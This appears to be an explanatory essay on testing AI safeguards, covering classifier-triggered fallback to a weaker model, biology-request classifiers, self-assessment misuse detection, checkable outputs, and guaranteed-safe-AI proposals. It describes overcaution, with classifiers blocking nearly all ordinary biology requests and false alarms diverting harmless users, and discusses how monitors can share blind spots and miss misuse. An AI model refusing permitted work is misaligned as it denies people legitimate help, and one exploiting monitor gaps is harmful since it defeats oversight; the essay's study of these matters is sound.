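According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier interrupts an answer that is already appearing, the second model continues from the text so far but does not receive the other parts of the answer, such as requests to run a program. If the database agent's software had already acted on a request to delete a record, the text passed to the second model might not mention the deletion. Testers should force a handover just after each kind of request, then inspect the database.

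The fallback can also run out of capacity, which tests with one user would not reveal. If the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. A newly discovered software flaw could lead thousands of security teams to send similar requests within an hour, much as the San Francisco power cut led many robotaxis to send help requests at once.

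With Anthropic's automatic fallback, a conversation that has switched to the second, weaker model stays there for about an hour. This prevents repeated switching, but one false alarm can affect many later requests. Testers should therefore count every answer from the weaker model, not just the switches.

They can do this only if the system records each switch. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that Fable 5 launched with a separate safeguard for work on developing advanced language models, and that the launch announcement did not mention this safeguard. Anthropic later changed it so that it also switches to an Opus model.

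### When "unsafe" has no exact definition

The classifier is the hardest part of this arrangement to test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The same question could come from a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack, so its wording may not show whether an answer would be dangerous.

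Anthropic first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, and retrained and tested the classifier. The new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, a substantial improvement for ordinary users. In its announcement, Anthropic says the new version still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't report how many it misses. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much protection was lost, if any.

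Measuring a miss rate also requires a standard for what counts as harmful. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a method that Anthropic uses to look for misuse, in which Fable 5 assesses the safety of its own conversation after each response. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

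These figures measure agreement with the other classifier. If both overlook the same kind of misuse, the test won't count it as a miss. Some apparent false positives might also be real misuse, because the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not identify.

The method would also flag too many harmless conversations to control a fallback by itself. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. The method would flag 78 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so nearly 130 harmless conversations would be switched to the weaker model for every harmful one.

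### Outputs that a program can check

Testing is much easier when a conventional program can recognise a correct result. For example, it can compare every record in the new database with its original, whichever model copied it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extending this to more general answers by having the AI system supply something like a proof. An automated checker would then verify the reasoning and look up the facts it relies on.

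They expect only limited assurance from this, because the facts are harder to check than the logic. If an answer assumes that a patient has no allergies, the checker can confirm that the recommended drug follows from the assumption, but it would need the patient's records to confirm the assumption.

GURU, a system from the company MSBAI, applies the idea to engineering. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a design in which learned models propose actions, conventional rules check them against fixed limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. Language models translate the user's request into structured data and help people review evidence, but make no consequential decisions.

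The main example is simulating airflow around an aircraft. Learned models help choose the settings, and the rules check things such as units and permitted ranges. A conventional simulator then runs the case, and the result counts only if the calculation settles on a stable solution. With an improved method for building the simulation grid, the share of usable simulations on new aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 cases, with one attempt at each.

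In an earlier version, the team switched off the rules to measure their effect. The average share of the aircraft's surface with a fine enough grid fell from 98% to 85% across 312 surfaces. Switching off two of the learned parts reduced the share by more, 23 and 18 points. The drop from switching off the rules is good evidence that they improve the work, but it doesn't measure how often they let an unsafe action through.

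The simulator's result overrides the learned model's prediction because the prediction can be wrong. In one case, the model gave a simulation a 90% chance of success, but the calculation broke down. The mistake wasted only some computing time. An aircraft in flight can't try a command and discard the result, so this kind of check works best where a trial does no damage.

A simulator can also produce a valid result for the wrong problem. If the language model turns a request for Mach 0.3 into Mach 3, and both speeds are within the permitted range, the rules would not catch the error. Someone has to test the translation separately or ask the user to confirm it.

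Grosvenor and colleagues also tested agents that operate ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results. With better retrieval of instructions and extra training, the agents succeeded in 112 of 150 attempts, up from 82. They note that a command can run without an error and still not do what the user wanted, so even here, checking only for error messages would miss some failures.

The agenda by Zheng and colleagues recommends a similar division for vehicles and robots. Large general-purpose models would help describe the surroundings and propose plans, but would not control the machine directly. Their output would be explicit, such as a list of objects and positions, so that conventional software could check it. A Simplex arrangement would be the last layer of protection.

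Some of the limits in that arrangement would still come from tests. For example, engineers might find that a robot becomes unreliable when its estimated position error exceeds 20 centimetres, and set the overseer to intervene at that point. They could prove that the overseer always intervenes at 20 centimetres, but not that 20 centimetres is the right limit. Zheng and colleagues therefore say such limits are not formal guarantees.

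They also see a role for language models in writing tests. In a system called TARGET, a model translates traffic rules into a small formal language, and conventional software checks the translation before turning it into driving scenarios. This could save a lot of work. But a well-formed translation can still misstate the rule, and a car could then pass a test of the wrong requirement.

### Guarding the AI or making it trustworthy

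Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to justify relying on AI. In the "dependability" approach, engineers surround the AI with simpler protective parts and, in the pure form, do not rely on the AI itself to behave well. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they train, test and restrict the AI until they are willing to rely on its behaviour. Most designs fall in between. Fable's classifiers are separate from the main model, but they are also learned systems.

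Training language models to be trustworthy includes feedback from people or from another AI system that compares answers with written principles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this seems effective but liken it to a fox guarding a henhouse. They argue that if the model misunderstands a request, its internal protection may misunderstand it in the same way. They raise the same objection to an overseer that relies on the ML component's picture of its surroundings.

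They also doubt that testing can remove serious rare failures, citing an example from Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail once in a million uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen nearly all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Fixing the faults they had seen in the second system would reduce its failure rate by about 1%.

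If language models resemble the second system, most of the danger could remain after years of corrections. Bloomfield and Rushby expect minor failures to become less frequent but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones. They worry that better models will tempt developers to remove external checks.

External checks are also difficult, because applying a general rule requires context. A request to rewrite an essay might come from someone improving their English or from a student hiding plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules can't provide assurance for a general-purpose tool. They recommend that AI companies let developers add their own checks for particular applications, where somebody knows what could go wrong.

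Their description of most general-purpose systems as having no understanding of the world is now dated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the latest version of Claude solved two open problems in black hole physics, which is hard to reconcile with having no such understanding. But their argument about rare failures doesn't depend on that description, because a very capable model can still have thousands of faults that nobody has seen.

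### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that none will occur.

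Proofs are attractive because a simple program can check them without relying on whoever wrote them, so even an untrusted AI system could write them. The labour of writing proofs used to be a strong practical objection, but it is now much weaker. Anthropic reports that its latest models produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative because they think it is currently infeasible to understand AI systems well enough. The model of the world and the specification are also hard to get right. The proof for the car that braked too late in the rain was correct, but it relied on a model that assumed a dry road. For a biology question, the model would have to predict what any reader might do with the answer, and the specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof.

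Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything an AI system might do. For the database agent, the model is a description of the database, and the specification is that no record is lost or changed. Proving this looks feasible today. As proofs become easier to produce, engineers should be able to verify larger conventional overseers and backups, but people will still have to test whether the models behind those proofs match the world.
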